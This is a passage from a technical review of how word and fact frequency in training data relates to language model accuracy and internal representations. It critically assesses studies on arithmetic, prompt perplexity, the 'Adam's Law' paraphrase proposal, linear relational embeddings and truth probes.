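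For the same reason, a question that nobody has ever written can have a low perplexity if each word is easy to predict from the words before it. Writing a sentence twice makes the whole text rarer but usually lowers its perplexity, because a model can predict the second copy from the first. Common words can also form a very improbable text. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) uses the odd sentence "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and a shuffled version, "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" The two contain the same nine words, but the second is much less probable.

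Perplexity also depends on the model. Training a model to follow instructions can change the perplexity of a prompt without changing how often the prompt occurred in pre-training. Some commercial services reveal too few probabilities to calculate perplexity, so a researcher may have to use the perplexity from a different model.

### Frequent numbers in arithmetic

Razeghi and colleagues found a large frequency effect in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Its developers had trained it on the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of English text that anyone can search. The researchers asked questions such as "What is 24 times 18?", with a first number below 100 and a second number from 1 to 50. They calculated the model's average accuracy for each first number and then a performance gap:

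gap = accuracy on the most frequent 10% of numbers − accuracy on the least frequent 10%.

With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9% of the multiplications right, and the gap was 77.6 percentage points. For addition, accuracy was 88.2% and the gap was 16.8 points. The model's accuracy was over 20 points higher when multiplying 24 than when multiplying 23. Even the "rare" numbers typically occur millions of times in the Pile, the model's training data.

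However, the numbers people write most often are small and round, and multiplying by 2 or 10 is easier than multiplying by 87. Some of the gap may therefore reflect difficulty rather than frequency, and Razeghi and colleagues say they are not making a causal claim.

With eight examples in the prompt, GPT-J converted decades to years with 99.6% accuracy and no gap between frequent and rare numbers. The task only requires adding a zero, and a model that has learned a simple rule may be able to apply it to rare numbers as well as frequent ones. But any gap has to shrink as overall accuracy approaches 0% or 100%, so gaps are hard to compare between tasks of very different difficulty.

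Biderman and colleagues repeated the multiplication test on Pythia, a set of models of different sizes that they trained on the same data in the same order. They saved each model at many points during training and, for each saved version, counted only the text it had seen so far. The table shows the gap in percentage points with four examples in the prompt.

| Training steps | 160 million parameters | 1 billion | 2.8 billion | 12 billion |
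|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| 65,000 | 4.0 | 12.8 | 34.4 | 47.0 |
| 143,000 | 8.6 | 12.8 | 66.0 | 75.6 |

The smallest models rarely multiplied anything correctly, so there could be little gap between their accuracy on frequent and rare numbers. The larger models improved mostly on the frequent numbers. Since all the models saw the same data, differences between corpora can't explain this pattern. But learning the easy multiplications first would produce a similar pattern. Training ended before any model had mastered multiplication, so the experiment can't show whether the gap would eventually close.

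Biderman and colleagues found a related effect for facts. Their larger models answered TriviaQA trivia questions more accurately when the names in the question and its answer had occurred together more often in the training data. The next section covers how a fact's frequency relates to the way a model represents it internally.

The arithmetic tests keep the wording the same and change the numbers, which changes the correct answer. These questions are minimal pairs, so the results do not show that rewording a question in more common language would help.

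### Prompts with low perplexity

Gonen and colleagues wrote a few prompts by hand for each task, had GPT-3 paraphrase them, and then translated the results into other languages and back into English. This gave them around 100 or more wordings per task, which they tested on OPT and on Bloom, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters.

Changing the wording sometimes changed accuracy a lot. On the news task, the largest OPT model was 40.9% accurate with "What is this piece of news regarding?" and 71.2% accurate with "What is the most accurate label for this news article?" Across all 108 wordings, the correlation between perplexity and accuracy was −0.77, so wordings with lower perplexity tended to get more accurate answers.

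The relationship was weaker on most other classification tasks. For the same model, the correlation was −0.51 for sorting encyclopedia entries by topic and −0.30 for identifying emotions. It was close to zero for judging grammar, and slightly positive for classifying film reviews and detecting offensive tweets. Choosing prompts by low perplexity raised accuracy by an average of 1.8 points in OPT and 2.3 in Bloom.

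Perplexity may not be the cause even where the correlation is strong. The prompt that asks for a "label" describes the task more precisely than the one that asks what the news is "regarding", and each prompt ended with a list of possible labels. Machine paraphrasing can also produce sentences that are both unusual and unclear. The perplexity measurement also included both the prompt and the text to classify. A film review can run to hundreds of words, so the wording of a one-line prompt has little effect on the average.

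Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023), in *The language of prompting*, used a more controlled design and found no general advantage for low-perplexity prompts. They wrote 550 prompts by hand, in sets whose members differed in one respect, such as the tense or a single synonym. They tested five models with 1.3 to 30 billion parameters on six datasets, and the correlation between perplexity and performance was positive for some pairs of model and dataset and negative for others. On CommitmentBank, which tests whether a statement follows from a text, it was −0.59 for OPT 30B but 0.46 for LLaMA 30B, which tended to do better with higher-perplexity prompts.

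Frequent words had no consistent advantage either. OPT-IML 30B, a version of OPT trained to follow instructions, classified film reviews with 92.9% accuracy when the prompt called each one an "appraisal" and 88.8% when it used "review", the usual word in the instructions the model was trained on. The 1.3-billion-parameter version was more accurate with "review" (93.2%) than with "appraisal" (90.5%).

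The prompts in this study are not all paraphrases. "Must you find this movie review positive?" is a strange question and means something different from "Do you find this movie review positive?" Including an instruction also did not always help. On a set of yes/no questions about short passages, OPT-IML 30B was right 72.0% of the time with no instruction, which was better than its average with any set of prompts.

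The two studies may disagree partly because their prompts varied by different amounts. Perplexity can separate clumsy machine paraphrases from natural prompts. But when prompts differ by one ordinary word, the word's other effects can easily outweigh a small difference in perplexity. Both results would then be consistent with very unnatural prompts doing worse, and with perplexity being a poor guide to choosing between natural ones.

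### Common answers matter more than common questions

McCoy and colleagues separated how common a task is from how probable the question and the answer are. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 mostly on tasks with one correct answer that a simple procedure can find. One example is the cipher rot-13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. People use rot-13 online to hide spoilers, and it is about 60 times as common in Internet text as rot-2, which shifts letters by two places.

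McCoy and colleagues varied the probability of a text by taking 100 sentences from a news site, replacing some words with unlikely ones, and then shuffling the result. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy in the most and least common conditions.

| What varied | Test | Common | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | translating into Pig Latin or a rare variant of it | 42% | 23% |
| Answer | decoding rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
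| Answer | putting reversed words back in order | 97% | 53% |
| Question | encoding a sentence in rot-13 | 21% | 11% |
| Fact | giving a public figure's birthday | 99% | 23% |

The probability of the answer had a significant effect in every experiment that varied it. The probability of the question mattered less reliably. It had no significant effect when GPT-4 reversed sentences, translated them into Pig Latin or formed acronyms, and its effects on counting were inconsistent.

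McCoy and colleagues explain this difference with Bayes' rule:

P(answer | question) ∝ P(question | answer) × P(answer).

A cipher has only one correct decoding, so how common the answer is in ordinary text should make no difference. It can matter when a model decodes imperfectly, because the model then gives some probability to wrong answers. Suppose the coded letters favour the correct sentence over a wrong one by 10 to 1, but the wrong sentence is 100 times as common in ordinary text. Multiplying the wrong sentence's odds of 1 to 10 by 100 gives odds of 10 to 1 in its favour. The formula describes the problem a model has to solve, and the model may solve it without doing this calculation.

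Encoding and decoding rot-13 are the same operation, because the alphabet has 26 letters and shifting by 13 twice restores the original text. Yet GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences correctly and encoded only 21%. Decoding turns gibberish into English and encoding does the reverse, so GPT-4 evidently had more trouble producing improbable text than reading it.

McCoy and colleagues also tested whether frequent numbers are simply easier. They asked the models to count letters or words in lists whose length was a frequent number, and in lists one or two items longer or shorter. The average length was the same in both groups, but the models were much more accurate when the answer was a frequent number. GPT-4, for instance, correctly counted 30 letters but also answered 30 when there were 29.

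These results suggest that frequency has a limited effect on how models answer paraphrases. Two paraphrases have the same correct answer, so they differ only in the probability of the question, which had the least reliable effect. With a minimal pair, a model may give the more common answer to both questions. For instance, "Sydney" is a more common name than "Canberra", so a model could wrongly give it as Australia's capital.

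A follow-up study, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), repeated many of the tests on o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason before it answers. The model did much better than earlier ones on many of them but showed the same overall patterns. GPT-4 and o1 are several generations old by late 2026, so their scores don't show what current systems can do.

### The formula behind Adam's Law

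Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026), in *Adam's Law*, make a broader claim about wording. They propose that, among paraphrases, people should use the one with the most frequent wording, both in prompts and in training data. They measure this with the geometric mean of the word frequencies:

score = (*f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*_K)^(1/K),

where *K* is the number of words and *f*₁ to *f*_K are their frequencies in public text. If three words occur 1,000, 100 and 10 times per million words, their product is 1,000,000 and the score is its cube root, 100. Replacing the last word with one that occurs 0.01 times per million reduces the product to 1,000 and the score to 10. A thousandfold drop in one word's frequency thus reduces the score of a three-word text by a factor of ten. In a 25-word question, the same replacement reduces it by a factor of only 1.3.

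If the frequencies are shares of all words, the score is exactly 1 divided by the perplexity of a model that ignores context. The score therefore doesn't measure whether a phrasing is natural. McCoy and colleagues' sentence about dogs climbing a jungle gets the same score before and after shuffling, although they assign the two versions different levels of probability.

A single word with a frequency of zero also makes the whole score zero. To reduce this problem, Lu and colleagues ask the model to continue the texts as stories. They then calculate a second score from the words it writes and combine it with the first. Translation results were worse without this step.

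Lu and colleagues also prove that the higher-scoring of two paraphrases has the lower perplexity if the ratio between their scores outweighs both the model's errors about word frequency and the effect of context on each text. Suppose context makes an average word in each paraphrase 20 times as probable as its overall frequency suggests. Even if the model makes no errors about frequency, the proof then applies only when one score is over 400 (20 × 20) times the other. They point out that the conclusion can hold outside these conditions. They also acknowledge that lower perplexity does not formally imply better answers, so the law depends on experiments for support.

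### The 738 pairs of maths problems

The main experiment uses GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with 1,319 test questions. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each question 20 times, and Lu and colleagues kept the rewrites with the highest and lowest scores. Three annotators compared these two rewrites with the original. The researchers dropped a question if any annotator was not sure that all three versions meant the same thing, which left 738 pairs.

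| Model | Rare wording | Common wording | Gain in points | Extra correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.55% | 71.54% | 7.99 | 59 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.70% | 68.70% | 8.00 | 59 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.49% | 88.75% | 8.26 | 61 |

These gains are differences between two rewrites, so they do not show that common wording improves on the original questions. The rare wording may instead have made the questions worse.

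The rare versions were also harder to read. Lu and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to use "less common, more complex words" in one set and "more common, simpler words" in the other. On a standard formula for reading difficulty, the rare versions scored a school grade of 6.35 and the common ones 4.36. Lu and colleagues reply that complexity and frequency are only weakly correlated across their texts. But even if the correlation is weak across different problems, the rare and common versions of the same problem still differ by about two grades.

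The scores are surprisingly low. Models of this generation typically get about 90% or more on GSM8K. Accuracy with common wording also stopped rising with size among the Qwen 2.5 models that Lu and colleagues tested. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 69.0%, and the 72-billion-parameter model scored 68.6%. Llama answered nearly 89% of the same questions correctly, so damaged questions can't explain most of the shortfall. A scoring rule that rejected some correct answers could explain it, as could a limit that cut off long answers. If complex questions led to longer or less regular answers, such a problem could also account for part of the eight points.

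Another odd result reported by Lu and colleagues is that whenever a model answered the rare version of a question correctly, it also answered the common version correctly. Paired accuracy therefore equals accuracy on the rare version, the highest value possible. Rewording would normally turn at least a few right answers wrong, but all 179 changes across the three models from rare to common wording went from wrong to right. If each change independently had just a 5% chance of going the other way, the chance that none would do so is about 1 in 10,000. Explaining why the pattern is so regular would require checking the individual answers.

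### Translation, common sense and tool use

In translation from English, common wording got higher BLEU scores for 99 of 100 languages with DeepSeek-V3 and 95 with GPT-4o-mini. BLEU measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference translation. Lu and colleagues also compared 144 pairs of phrasings matched for how deeply their sentence structures were nested. Common wording still scored 4.78 BLEU points higher, so nesting depth does not explain the difference.

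But BLEU may penalise a faithful translation of the rare version, because the human reference translates the original sentence and the rewrite can differ from it in wording or meaning. In one example, "Two songs from the movie" became "Two musical selections from the cinematic production". DeepSeek or GPT-4o-mini could translate every word of the rewrite correctly and still share few words with the reference. In another example, "severe child abuse" became "intense child exploitation", which has a slightly different meaning.

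The gains were smaller on multiple-choice questions about common sense, where the correct answer doesn't depend on the wording of a reference text. Common wording raised accuracy by 1.7 to 2.3 percentage points in three models, or 10 to 13 more correct answers out of 575. In a test of whether models used software tools correctly, DeepSeek-V3 gained one correct answer out of 114, and GPT-4o-mini gained six.

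### Training on common wording

Lu and colleagues also fine-tuned (further trained) Qwen 2.5 7B to translate from English into four languages. They compared training on rare wording, training on common wording, and training on common wording with the sentences that had the lowest frequency scores first. The table gives the BLEU scores, which have a maximum of 100.

| Training sentences | Kabuverdianu | Kikuyu | Pangasinan | Latvian |
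|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare wording | 4.39 | 1.42 | 3.91 | 3.22 |
| Common wording | 5.25 | 1.24 | 3.78 | 3.92 |
| Common wording, lowest scores first | 5.40 | 1.66 | 4.91 | 4.60 |

Without the special order, common wording got better BLEU scores for two languages and worse scores for the other two. On chrF, a measure that also compares sequences of letters, it did better for three of the four. The ordered version did best on both measures for every language. But no version used rare wording in the same order, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the improvement requires common wording. All the translations also had low BLEU scores, and small differences between such low scores may have little practical meaning.

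### What a fair test would hold constant

A fair test of whether common wording gets better answers would vary the wording's frequency while holding constant its meaning, length, sentence structure, reading level and the form of the answer. Spelling variants are a simple place to start. "Colour" and "color" mean the same and are equally easy to understand, but one is more frequent in most collections of text. A researcher would still have to check that the tokenizer doesn't split one spelling into more pieces than the other.

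For longer phrasings, writers could produce several equally simple versions of a question without knowing which ones the researchers would classify as rare. People could then answer the versions to check that they are equally difficult. The test should include the original question, repeated runs of each version, and the neutral-paraphrase control that Yang, Levy and colleagues recommend.

Some pairs should also differ on one measure but not on another. For example, two natural questions could use equally frequent words, one in a common sentence pattern and the other in an uncommon one. Adam's Law predicts no difference between them, while an explanation based on perplexity predicts that the more expected version will get better answers.

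Ideally, the researchers would count all of these frequencies in the model's own training data. Even those counts wouldn't separate the effect of frequency from the effect of clarity, since some wordings may be common because they are clear. To separate the two, researchers have to control how often a model sees each wording during training.

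## How training frequency shows up in internal representations

A model that answers questions about common facts more accurately than questions about rare ones may also represent the two differently. Researchers have found that frequency correlates with the hidden states of single tokens, short phrases, facts and whole statements, but the evidence is stronger for how often a fact occurs than for how common its wording is.

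### Rare tokens that stay close together

A token enters the network as its *embedding*, a vector from a table with one row for each vocabulary entry. A training step updates a token's row only if the token occurs in that step's batch of text. (Some models use the same table to score possible next tokens, and then every row changes a little at every step.)

Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, calculated how unequal these updates are. If a token makes up a share *f* of the text, and training takes τ steps with *n* tokens in each batch, the expected number of updates is

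N = τ × (1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ).

Their example uses 200 billion training tokens in batches of 16,384, which takes about 12.2 million steps. A token that occurs once in 120 million gets about 1,660 updates. A token that makes up 0.8% of the text is in practically every batch, so it gets about 12.2 million, or roughly 7,000 times as many. (The paper gives 1.66 billion for common tokens, but that is how often they occur, and there are far fewer steps than that.)

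A rare token's embedding gets so few updates that it may stay near its random starting values. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) found that the embeddings of most rarer words remained correlated with their starting values. But each occurrence moved a rare word's embedding further than a common word's, so the difference in the number of updates overstates the rare word's disadvantage. Jaiswal and colleagues also treat the short embeddings of rare tokens in their model as a sign of too little training. Earlier studies cited in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) found that frequent tokens had the shorter embeddings, so length alone is a poor sign of too little training.

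Poorly trained embeddings could matter for minimal pairs, such as a question about the safe dose of ibuprofen and the same question about acetaminophen, which need different answers. Jaiswal and colleagues put pairs of words like these into otherwise identical sentences and measured the distance between the two tokens' hidden states in a standard model with a billion parameters. They also tested years, such as 1847 and 1849, and the words "their" and "there". The average distance stayed close to zero through most of the layers and grew only towards the end. For the years, it was still small at the last layer.

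They argue that later layers can't properly separate states this close. Suppose two states are a distance δ apart, and a layer's MLP can stretch any distance by at most a factor *L*. If the correct outputs for the two tokens are a distance *C* apart, the MLP must miss at least one of them by

(*C* − *L*δ) / 2

or more. With δ = 0.1, *L* = 5 and *C* = 2, the error is at least 0.75.

The bound is correct for one MLP, but several layers in a row can stretch a distance much further, and the measurements suggest that they do. The two sentences are identical up to the token that differs, so the separation in the last layers must come from later layers amplifying the small difference in the middle ones. Rarity can't fully explain why the middle-layer states are so close, because "their" and "there" are among the most common words in English. The states are probably close partly because the surrounding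 text is the same.

Jaiswal and colleagues' remedy, also called TIDE, feeds extra tables of token vectors into every layer, so the network doesn't depend on a single lookup at the start. They compared a standard model with a version that had eight extra tables, both trained on the same amount of text. With the extra tables, the prediction loss was 0.704 lower for the rarest tenth of tokens, which corresponds to doubling the probability of the correct token. For the most common tenth it was 0.068 lower, a rise of about 7% in probability. The states of similar tokens were also further apart, especially for the years. The standard design evidently handles rare tokens worse than it could. But the tables also give the model more room to memorise, so the improvement doesn't prove that a shortage of updates was the problem.

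### Frequent phrases as units

Linguists disagree about whether people build a phrase like "pick up" from its two words each time or retrieve it whole. One view is that people come to store frequent phrases whole. In *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models*, Houghton, Zhou and Pluth (2026) looked for the same pattern in language models.

They trained a probe at each layer to distinguish the hidden state of "up", used as an ordinary preposition, from the states of other words in the same sentences. Then they applied the probe to "up" in phrases with a verb. If a phrase has become a unit, its "up" should look less like the ordinary preposition, and the probe should give it a lower score. They compared the scores with two properties of each phrase. One was how often the phrase occurs, and the other was its predictability, or the log odds that "up"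 follows the verb:

log [count(verb + up) / (count(verb) − count(verb + up))].

If a verb occurs 1,000 times and "up" follows it 200 times, the odds are 200 to 800 and the predictability is log(0.25), or about −1.4.

The researchers tested 4,081 phrases on OLMo-3 7B, the largest text model in the study, from the Allen Institute for AI. At the last layer, an average phrase scored 8.25 in log odds. Phrases with a frequency one standard deviation higher scored 1.00 lower, and phrases with a predictability one standard deviation higher scored 2.72 lower. Three small models that the researchers trained on only 150 million tokens showed the same two effects, but more weakly. In Whisper, a speech recognition model, the part that writes the transcript also showed both effects, but the part that processes the sound showed no clear frequency effect at its last layer.

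These shifts are gradual. A phrase one standard deviation above average on both measures would still score about 4.5 in OLMo-3, which means the probe assigns a 99% probability to the word being "up". Houghton and colleagues describe a continuum between stored and assembled phrases rather than a sharp boundary.

A change in meaning could also produce the shift, since "up" means different things in "give up" and "climb up", and common phrases may be more idiomatic. To check this, the researchers trained another probe to also detect "up" inside words such as "cup" and "puppy", where it has no meaning of its own. The effect of frequency remained in all four text models. Predictability still lowered the score in OLMo-3, but had no effect in one small model and raised the score in another. This test only partly rules out a change in meaning, because half of the probe's positive examples were still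 ordinary prepositions.

The finding suggests that paraphrasing a familiar phrase can change the model's internal representation more than the meanings of the separate words would predict. "Who came up with the theory?" and "Who devised the theory?" ask for the same name, but only the first contains a common phrase, "came up with", which the model may represent differently from the sum of its words. Houghton and colleagues studied a single English construction and did not test whether the shift in representation affects the model's answers.

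### Facts that fit a linear map

How often a fact appears in training data is more strongly connected to a model's internal states. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied facts as triplets of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Miles Davis, plays the instrument, trumpet). They examined when a single linear map can reproduce how the model gets from the subject to the object.

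Take the prompt "Miles Davis plays the". Let *s* be the hidden state at the musician's name in a middle layer, and *o* the top-layer last-token state that produces "trumpet". Between the two lie many layers of non-linear calculation. A *linear relational embedding*, or LRE, replaces all of them with

*o* ≈ *W s* + *b*,

using the same matrix *W* and vector *b* for every musician. To find *W*, the researchers took eight musicians and calculated, for each one, how much every number in *o* changes when each number in *s* changes slightly. They averaged the eight results and rescaled the average, because the raw average tends to understate the slope. The vector *b* supplies the part of *o* that doesn't depend on the subject.

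They scored each LRE in two ways. *Faithfulness* is how often the map predicts the same object as the full model. *Causality* is how often the map can be used in reverse to change the model's answer. To make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, the researchers replace *s* with

*s*′ = *s* + *W*⁺(*o*′ − *o*),

where *o*′ is the top-layer state for a guitarist and *W*⁺ is an approximate inverse of *W*. The edit succeeds if the model then answers "guitar". Merullo and colleagues relied mainly on causality, because a model early in training may predict the same token for almost every subject, which makes faithfulness high for a trivial reason. (The name refers to these edits of hidden states. It doesn't mean that frequency causes anything.)

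To count how often each fact appeared, the researchers searched the training text of two OLMo models for more than 10,000 subjects and objects. They counted a co-occurrence whenever a subject and its object appeared in the same training sequence. The search covered about 2 trillion tokens and took about a day on 900 processors. It followed the order in which the models saw the text, so the researchers could compare eight saved versions of each model with the counts up to each version's point in training. For GPT-J, they had only the totals for the whole Pile.

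Across 24 relations, the average number of co-occurrences had a correlation of 0.82 with causality. The correlation was weaker for how often the subject occurred (0.66) or the object (0.59). Causality was above 0.9 on average once the subjects and objects in a relation co-occurred often enough:

| Model | Parameters | Average co-occurrences needed |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 1 billion | about 4,000 |
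| GPT-J | 6 billion | about 2,000 |
| OLMo-7B | 7 billion | about 1,000 |

The larger models needed fewer co-occurrences, although three models are too few to establish a trend. Relations that passed the threshold early in training already had good LREs then, which is evidence against linear maps simply appearing once a model has become generally capable.

A model can also know facts for which no good linear map exists. With five examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but causality for this relation was only 44%. The stars and their constellations had co-occurred about 21 times on average. The threshold therefore applies to finding a linear map, and a model can learn a fact from far fewer occurrences.

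A map can also work well without the model having a separate mechanism for each relation. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2025) applied the map for each relation to the subjects of all the others, and found that the maps pick out broad properties, such as the country connected with something, whether a capital city or a food. Such a map could give the right country for both "Which country has Lima as its capital?" and "Which country does ceviche come from?" without representing how the questions differ.

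The counts also do not measure how common a wording is. Merullo and colleagues did not examine how the training text presents the facts, and they speculate that it matters little. However, *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) cites research in which how linear a relation was depended on its phrasing, the model and the layer. A frequent fact may therefore have a good linear map under one wording of the question and a worse one under another.

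### Estimating frequency from the representation

Merullo and colleagues also trained a statistical model to estimate how often an object occurs in the training text from the quality of the LRE and the probability that the language model gives the correct answer. For OLMo-7B, the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true number for about 70% of objects in relations the statistical model had not been fitted to.

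If such estimates transfer between models, they could reveal something about the training data of models whose developers publish the parameters but not the text. When the researchers fitted the statistical model on OLMo with the LRE measures and applied it to GPT-J, it was right for 65% of objects. Using only answer probabilities and accuracy gave 42%, and always guessing the average frequency gave 31%. Transfer from GPT-J to OLMo was weaker, with 49% for the LRE measures and 41% for both alternatives.

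Some individual estimates for GPT-J were far off:

| Fact | Estimated occurrences of the object | Actual occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| Menangle Park is in Australia | 2,986,989 | 3,582,602 |
| Arcturus is in Boötes | 974,550 | 2,817 |
| Prince William's mother is Princess Diana | 5,826 | 27,094 |
| Prince Harry's mother is Princess Diana | 131 | 27,094 |

The last two estimates are for the same person, but one is 44 times the other. The method was also little better than guessing the average at estimating how often a particular subject and object co-occur, even though co-occurrence had the highest correlation with causality. That correlation is based on averages for whole relations, so it doesn't support a confident conclusion about any one fact.

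### Telling true from false after a statement changes

A more direct test of wording keeps the fact the same and changes how the text expresses it. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether a probe could still separate true statements from false ones after such changes. They used ten models, with one set of simple true and false statements and three sets of questions paired with right or wrong answers.

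Haller and colleagues trained a new probe on every altered version of the data and tested it on other statements altered in the same way. Retraining is a better test of whether the information is still there, because a probe can fail on new wording even when the hidden states still contain the information in a different form. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports such a failure in models trained on wrong answers, where a direction meant to detect honesty worked almost perfectly on the original questions but only slightly better than chance on paraphrases.

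They altered the statements in five ways:

- adding between one and five typing errors
- inserting stray punctuation, as often as every five characters
- changing the word order to resemble the speech of Yoda from *Star Wars*
- translating the text into French or Spanish
- negating the statement, which also reverses whether it is true

The study compared three ways to tell true statements from false ones: a linear probe, a small neural network, and asking the model whether the statement is correct. It scored each by AUC, the chance that a method ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, all three scored at least 0.96 on the original simple statements. The scores fell as the alterations raised the statements' average perplexity.

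To check that perplexity reflected the training text, Haller and colleagues counted how often each six-token sequence in the statements occurs in public data used to train OLMo. Across 12 versions of the simple statements, the rank correlation between these counts and perplexity was −0.69. True and false statements also became harder to separate as the counts fell. They conclude that models can judge truth mainly when a statement looks like their training data.

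But most of the alterations do more than make a statement rare. Inserting punctuation every five characters breaks words into unfamiliar tokens, so the model may no longer recognise what the statement is about. This would lower the counts, raise the perplexity and obscure whether the statement is true. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that uncommon but natural paraphrases would be a better test but are hard to generate automatically.

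Several of the paper's results also conflict with a simple frequency account. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, some topics with low perplexity withstood the alterations worst, though they should have done best if familiar text led to robust knowledge. In the table, a more negative slope means that AUC fell more steeply as perplexity rose.

| Topic | Original perplexity | Original AUC | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
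| High school US history | 6.3 | 0.81 | −1.80 |
| Marketing | 15.4 | 0.91 | −0.79 |
| Sociology | 16.0 | 0.80 | −0.57 |
| Electrical engineering | 19.3 | 0.64 | −0.20 |

These comparisons also have problems. The history questions are roughly ten times as long as the others, and long passages tend to have low perplexity because earlier sentences help predict later ones. Electrical engineering started at 0.64, so its score could not fall far before reaching chance. The clearest comparison is between marketing and sociology, which have similar perplexity and length but different slopes.

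Translation hardly changed the perplexity of statements, but it reduced the separation between true and false ones more than their perplexity would predict. This may be because a French sentence can use common wording to state a fact that appeared mostly in English in the training data. Machine translation errors could also contribute.

Negation had almost no effect on perplexity or on either probe. Every statement in the negated set was negated, so a probe could detect whether the original statement was true and learn to reverse the label. The probes' success therefore doesn't show that the hidden states register the word "not". The model's scores did fall when the researchers asked it directly, which fits the errors with negated questions described earlier.

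The largest model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, had the steepest decline with the neural-network probe. Its slope on the simple statements was −1.53, compared with −0.43 for the 8B version. But asking the models directly gave −0.37 for the larger one and −0.64 for the smaller, so the result may reflect the probe. The probes used the same six layer positions in both models: layers 16, 20, 24 and 28, the eighth from the end, and the last. These cover the second half of the 8B model, which has 32 layers. In the 70B model, which has 80, they skip everything between layer 28 and the eighth from the end. The slope also depends on the probability each model assigns to the altered text. If the larger model assigns it a higher probability, the same fall in AUC gives a steeper slope.

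### Popular subjects and reworded questions

Bajpai, Masud and Chakraborty (2024) had already studied the popularity of a fact, the wording of the question and the model's internal states together in *Information Anxiety in Large Language Models*. They used questions from PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions about people, places and works. They wrote ten wordings for each type of question, such as "What is the place of birth for [person]" and "Where was [person] born?", and tested Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

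The logit lens showed the correct answer emerging in earlier layers for popular subjects. But in the middle layers, a vector inside the MLP, which earlier research links to the retrieval of facts, varied more between wordings for popular questions than for obscure ones. The models also gave less attention to the key words in popular questions, and for some types of question their answers varied more in quality.

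The last finding has a simple alternative explanation. A change of wording can lower a model's score only if the model knows the answer. If it doesn't know who wrote an obscure film, it can get all ten wordings wrong, and its scores don't vary. This explanation doesn't apply to the differences inside the MLP, but it is unclear whether those differences affect the answers, because the models still gave the correct answer a higher probability when the subject was popular.

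Bajpai and colleagues measured popularity by Wikipedia page views, which may not match how often a subject occurs in training text. Llama 2 is also several generations old. Still, the study suggests that a model can learn a popular fact well without representing every wording of the question alike.

### What else changes with frequency

Frequent items differ from rare ones in other ways that could affect hidden states. Common words tend to be short and simple. Famous people have many well-known connections, so a model can infer one fact about them from others. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) found that the geometric arrangement of words in a model persisted despite large changes to how often particular words occur together, because the arrangement depends on many words at once. The co-occurrence count for Australia and Canberra may therefore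 be a proxy for a much wider pattern of text about countries and capitals.

Merullo and colleagues say they could not make causal claims because retraining models with altered frequencies was too expensive. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, trained small models of 163 million parameters with altered frequencies, but measured their answers rather than their hidden states. The models had to pick, for example, the larger of two countries. In natural text, a few countries occur very often and most are rare. A model trained on such text first learned to pick the more frequent country, so it would pick France over Brazil, although Brazil is larger. This shortcut often works, because larger countries also tend to be mentioned more often.

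When Chan and colleagues selected the training text so that all countries occurred about equally often, the shortcut became much weaker and the models learned sooner to compare areas. Frequency was therefore a cause of the early errors. After the frequency shortcut, many of the models for a time named whichever country came first, or whichever came last. A model that does this over-separates "between France and Brazil" and "between Brazil and France", which are paraphrases in this question. The same sequence of shortcuts appeared in OLMo-2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, though not for every task and size.

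Frequent items may also just be easier to measure. Some of the rare relations that seem to lack a linear map may have one that an LRE fitted to eight examples misses. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) used more examples per relation and a different training objective, and found linear structure where an earlier method had found none.

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) show in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that apparent differences in how models process rare and common tokens can come from the method used to find them. They gave five small models sequences such as A B C D … A B C, which the model has to continue with D, and drew the tokens from four frequency ranges. For each range, they searched for the *circuit*, the smallest set of connections in the network that still does the task. The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, and those for rare tokens were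 larger. But connections found with one range also worked for the others, and in all but the smallest model, the connections that most ranges shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating the search within the same range also gave different circuits. Finding different circuits for rare and common items is therefore not enough to show that a model processes them differently. Questions about rare facts could still involve different processing, because copying a token doesn't require knowing what it means.

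Variety is the hardest of these factors to separate from frequency. A fact that occurs 1,000 times usually occurs in hundreds of different sentences, some stating it directly and others mentioning it in passing. Merullo and colleagues' counts would be the same if one sentence about Canberra had occurred 1,000 times. A model trained on that one sentence might learn only to complete it, while a model trained on varied sentences might learn to answer the question even when it is worded in a way the model has never seen.

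## Training experiments that control how questions and facts are phrased

Counts from existing training text can't separate the effects of frequency, variety and clarity, so some researchers write the training text themselves. They invent facts that can't have appeared in any model's earlier training, train several models on texts that differ in one respect, and test all the models on the same questions. For example, a fact might appear 500 times in a single wording in one model's training text, and 100 times in each of five wordings in another's, so that only the variety differs.

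### One sentence pattern for each kind of fact

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, tested whether models learn to use a sentence's *syntactic template*, a frequent sequence of parts of speech, as a clue to its topic. "Where is Paris located?" and "Where is Mozart buried?" have the same template (adverb, verb, name, verb) but ask for different facts.

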